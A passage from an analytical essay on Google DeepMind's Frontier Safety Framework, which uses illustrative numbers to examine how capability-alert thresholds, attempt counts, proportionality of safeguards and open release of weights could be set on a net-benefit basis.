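Suppose new research shows that dangerous AI models score 2.5 on average instead of 2. With a harm weight of 100, the best cut-off rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Sensitivity is then 94% and specificity 83%, both higher than the developer originally expected, so raising the alert level is justified.

Suppose an AI model scores 0.9 and the developer raises the alert from 0.64 to 1.0 without any new evidence about these three numbers. A cut-off of 1.0 is best for a harm weight of 49, so the developer has roughly halved its harm weight to avoid an alert. This is motivated reasoning even if the AI model turns out to be safe.

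A run of false alarms isn't enough to justify raising the alert level. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all triggered the cyber alert, and it concluded that none had reached the critical level. In the illustrative example, the best alert level is −0.51, and only 2.8% of the AI models above it are dangerous. There's therefore an 89% chance that four independent alerts would all be false.

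But if every new AI model triggers an alert, the alert no longer helps the developer choose which models to study. Google DeepMind built the 13 harder challenges because it expected the older ones to become too easy. A harder test is a reasonable replacement if the developer decides in advance which result will trigger the new alert.

The company's handling of its alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more debatable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that the model had not. In September 2025 the company published version 3.0 of the framework, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Two months later it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not triggered the alert under the new version, although the model scored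 higher than Deep Think on some biology tests and about the same on a virology test.

There are good reasons to think this update was sound. High scores on written tests may not translate into success in a laboratory, and the company was considering early results from a laboratory trial with novices. The cyber alert was still triggered under the new version, and Google DeepMind kept its safeguards against weapons misuse. But the company made the change after an AI model had triggered the old alert, and the change made the outcome less strict. To show that the change was justified, the company could publish the old and new alert levels and apply each to both AI models. If Deep Think would not have triggered the new alert either, the company would need to explain what it had learned about the danger since the first alert.

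A developer can also change when an alert triggers, without changing its stated level, by changing the number of attempts allowed on each test. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. An AI model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Outsiders therefore need to know the testing procedure as well as the score that triggers the alert.

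### Proportionality

Google DeepMind says that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation." This approach considers the drawbacks of safeguards, as net-benefit analysis does. For example, the company recommends fairly modest protection for the weights of AI models at the critical level for cyberattacks, partly because defenders could respond with automated defenses. For AI models that can fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even if this substantially slows innovation, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt such security.

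The idea is sensible, but it doesn't determine which safeguards to choose. Suppose one set of safeguards prevents 90% of the harm and has drawbacks as bad as 0.05 wrongful holds. A stricter set prevents 99% of the harm but has drawbacks as bad as 0.30 wrongful holds. With a harm weight of 100, the stricter set is better only if the probability of danger is above about 2.8%. Without a probability and a harm weight, a company could call either choice proportionate.

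### Open release of weights

The framework comes closest to net-benefit analysis in its discussion of publishing an AI model's weights. Google DeepMind normally has to protect the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. But it can meet this requirement by judging that the benefits of releasing them openly "outweigh the risks." For misuse, it must separately judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. That would be difficult because, according to the framework, people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

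Open release can have large benefits because researchers can study the AI model directly, and users can adapt it or run it on their own computers. Keeping the weights private may also prevent little harm if a similar model is already open. But the clause's test is only whether open release is better than no release, even though the company could also offer the model through its own servers.

| | Benefits | Expected harm | Net benefit |
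|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release through the company's servers | 2.0 | 0.1 | **1.9** |
| Open release of weights | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In this illustrative example, the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, yet the public would be better off if the company kept the weights private. Keeping them private also lets the company switch to open release later, whereas open release is irreversible. A better rule would allow open release only if its additional benefits exceeded its additional harms, including the loss of the ability to withdraw the model.

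### What a net-benefit statement would add

To turn a risk judgment into a net-benefit statement, Google DeepMind would need much the same figures as Anthropic and OpenAI: a harm weight, a probability of danger, its alert's error rates, and the share of harm its safeguards prevent. It could then compare holding back the AI model with each kind of release.

Google DeepMind already has some of the information it would need to estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven stages. Experts estimated the cost of each stage, and the company estimated how much of the work AI could automate. It used these figures to estimate how much cheaper attacks could become. It would still have to estimate how many more attacks people would attempt at the lower cost, how many would succeed, and how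 much damage they would do.

This would be harder for automated AI research, whose risks Google DeepMind chose not to quantify because they are abstract and have no history. Google DeepMind could still publish the highest harm weight at which it would release an AI model. In the illustrative example, an AI model that scores 0 has about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it is justified at any harm weight below about 362. Critics could then argue that the true harm weight is higher than 362 without having to agree on what it is.
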